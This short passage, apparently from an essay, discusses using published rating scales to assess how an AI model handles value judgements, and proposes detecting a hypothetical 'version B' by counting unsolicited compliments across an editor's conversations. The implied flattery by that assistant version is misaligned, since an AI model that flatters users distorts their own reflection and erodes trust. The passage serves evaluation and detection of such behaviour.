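Outsiders could check some of this with the rating scales that Sharma and colleagues published. An assistant gets the best rating on their scale for value judgements if it helps a user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing one. To detect version B, a rater would have to apply that standard to the editor's full year of conversations as a whole, with her permission, and count the unsolicited compliments.
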